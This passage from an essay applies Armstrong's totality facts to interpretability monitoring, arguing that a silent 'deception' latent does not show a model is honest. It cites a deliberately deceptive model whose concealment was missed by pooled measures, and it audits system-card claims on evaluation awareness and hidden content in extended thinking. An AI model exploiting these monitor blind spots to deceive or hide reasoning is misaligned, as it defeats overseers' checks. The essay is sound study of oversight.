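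Researchers could avoid the problem by inspecting each new model from scratch, perhaps with automated tools. Trott answers that they would still need a theory of similarity to make sense of the results. A science of language models does need such a theory, but a company that only wants to monitor its own model could manage without one.

### When the deception feature is silent

Suppose that a company monitors a latent labelled "deception" and reports that it stayed inactive throughout a conversation, so the model was not being deceptive. The reasoning has two premises:

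1. The latent was inactive throughout the conversation.
2. Whenever the model deceives someone, the latent is active.

The conclusion follows, but the usual evidence about latents does not support the second premise. Researchers typically show that text that activates the latent involves deception, or that strengthening the latent makes the model deceive. Both could be true of a latent involved in only a tenth of the model's deceptions.

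Armstrong faced a similar gap in his account of truth. Suppose there are three swans on a lake, all of them white, and no black swan. The three white swans are not enough to make it true that there is no black swan there, since they could all be there along with a black one. Under his truthmaker principle, something must make this true, but Armstrong had rejected negative properties, so he added totality facts. Here, the totality fact is that these three are *all* the swans on the lake. Together with their being white, it rules out a black one.

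Bertrand Russell had argued similarly that a list of every particular fact would leave out the fact that the list was complete. Critics object that "these are all the swans" just means "there are no others", so Armstrong has reintroduced a negative fact. Even if they are right, a longer list of swans would never by itself show that there were no more.

However many deception latents researchers find inactive, they can infer that the model is not deceiving only with the further premise that those latents cover all the states through which it could deceive. That premise asserts what Armstrong called a totality fact, though he did not apply the idea to neural networks.

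Engineers know some totality facts about networks. If they built a layer with 4,096 numbers, a list of those numbers is complete. They also know how many latents an SAE has, because they chose the number. These facts don't establish that the latents include every state the model uses. When researchers tested SAEs on artificial data, the SAEs missed most of the rarer directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability depends on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms successful networks learn. If the conjecture fails for some form of deception, nobody will have labelled a latent for it.

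A state on the list can also escape detection. In the three-colour example, a small amount of green next to a lot of red gave a reading of zero. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* describes a case in a real model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to be deceptive. In the model's answers, 43 latents distinguished concealment from confession, and the result held up on separately released data. But the difference disappeared when the analysis pooled activity over whole conversations instead of the answers alone, so someone who used only the pooled measure would have missed the concealment.

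The premise also depends on what counts as deception. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. People can do this by leaving something out, without saying anything false, so a latent that responds only to false statements would miss some deceptions. A weaker definition counts a model as deceptive if it keeps giving answers that users predictably misunderstand, whatever its internal states. On that definition, an inactive latent has little bearing on whether the model deceived anyone, and researchers should study the users instead.

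A monitor's silence can still be evidence of honesty if researchers know how often the monitor misses deception. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 conversations are deceptive, and that the monitor catches 80 of them and raises false alarms on 9 of the 900 honest ones. It is silent in 911 conversations, of which 20 are deceptive, so silence lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 2%. But if half of the deceptive conversations involve a kind of deception it never detects, and it catches 80% of the rest, it misses 60, and the chance after silence is about 6%.

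Researchers can estimate the miss rate by training models to deceive in various ways and setting aside some kinds of deception when choosing which latents to monitor. If the monitor also catches the kinds set aside, it is more likely to catch kinds nobody has thought of. Such tests can support a claim like "this monitor misses about a fifth of deceptions of these kinds", which doesn't require a complete list.

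### Auditing a system card

Interpretability papers often use words that suggest more than their methods can establish. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They treated "is decodable from" as a claim about correlation, "mediates" as a claim about the effects of interventions, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as stronger claims than either. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could suggest more than the method supported.

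The figure depends on how we read conventional phrases. A writer may use "the circuit" to mean only the circuit that the researchers found, and the study gave "may encode" the same strength as "encodes". A more lenient count gave 47%. Seven of the language models that did the rating agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study measures how readers might misunderstand the papers, not how many of the findings are wrong.

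The same check works on the documents companies publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, has a section on the model's internals. A heading has no room for qualifications, so the discussion below is about what a reader might infer from the wording, not how good the evidence is.

| Heading | Kind of claim | What it needs |
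|---|---|---|
| "Internal representations mediating destructive actions" | Use | Changing the representations changes how often the model takes such actions |
| "The dual role of 'transgressive action' features" | Use, and perhaps the model's own units | Evidence for each role, and for more than a latent if "features" means more |
| "Measuring unverbalized evaluation awareness" | Decoding, with an interpretation | Evidence that the state tracks being tested, and not just text that looks like a test |
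| "Inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness" | Use | Evidence that the change doesn't disturb much else |

The word "awareness" needs the most support. A probe or latent might respond to the typical style of test questions, which the model could represent without using it to infer that it was being tested. The quotation marks around "transgressive action" help because they remind the reader that the phrase is a label someone gave to the features.

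An unofficial summary of the card, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If the guilt latent was active while the model misbehaved, that would suggest the model's state resembled its state on text about guilt, but it would not show that the model felt guilty or even that it had classified its own action as wrong.

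According to another unofficial summary, *Section 4b*, Anthropic used latents for concepts such as deception to search transcripts from the model's training. An automated system flagged the top 1% of transcripts by a latent's activity, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This is a sensible use of latents whose labels may be wrong, because someone can read a flagged transcript and see what the model did. But unflagged transcripts are weak evidence of good behaviour. If the cut-off comes from the same set of transcripts, the system flags about 1% of them for each latent, whether the model deceived people in one transcript in a thousand or one in ten.

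In the card's broadest conclusion, Anthropic calls the model its best aligned so far "by essentially all available measures", which leaves open what other measures might find. The heading "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", outside the section on internals, is a stronger claim. Extended thinking is the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and ruling out hidden messages there would require knowing that the tests covered every code the model could use.

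Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states this kind of premise separately. It argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is very unlikely, and cites the company's alignment assessment as one of four reasons. Another claim in the same argument is "Threat modeling is sufficient." That claim is about whether a list of threats is complete, not a list of features. But because Anthropic states it openly, a critic can accept every test result and still dispute whether the list is complete.
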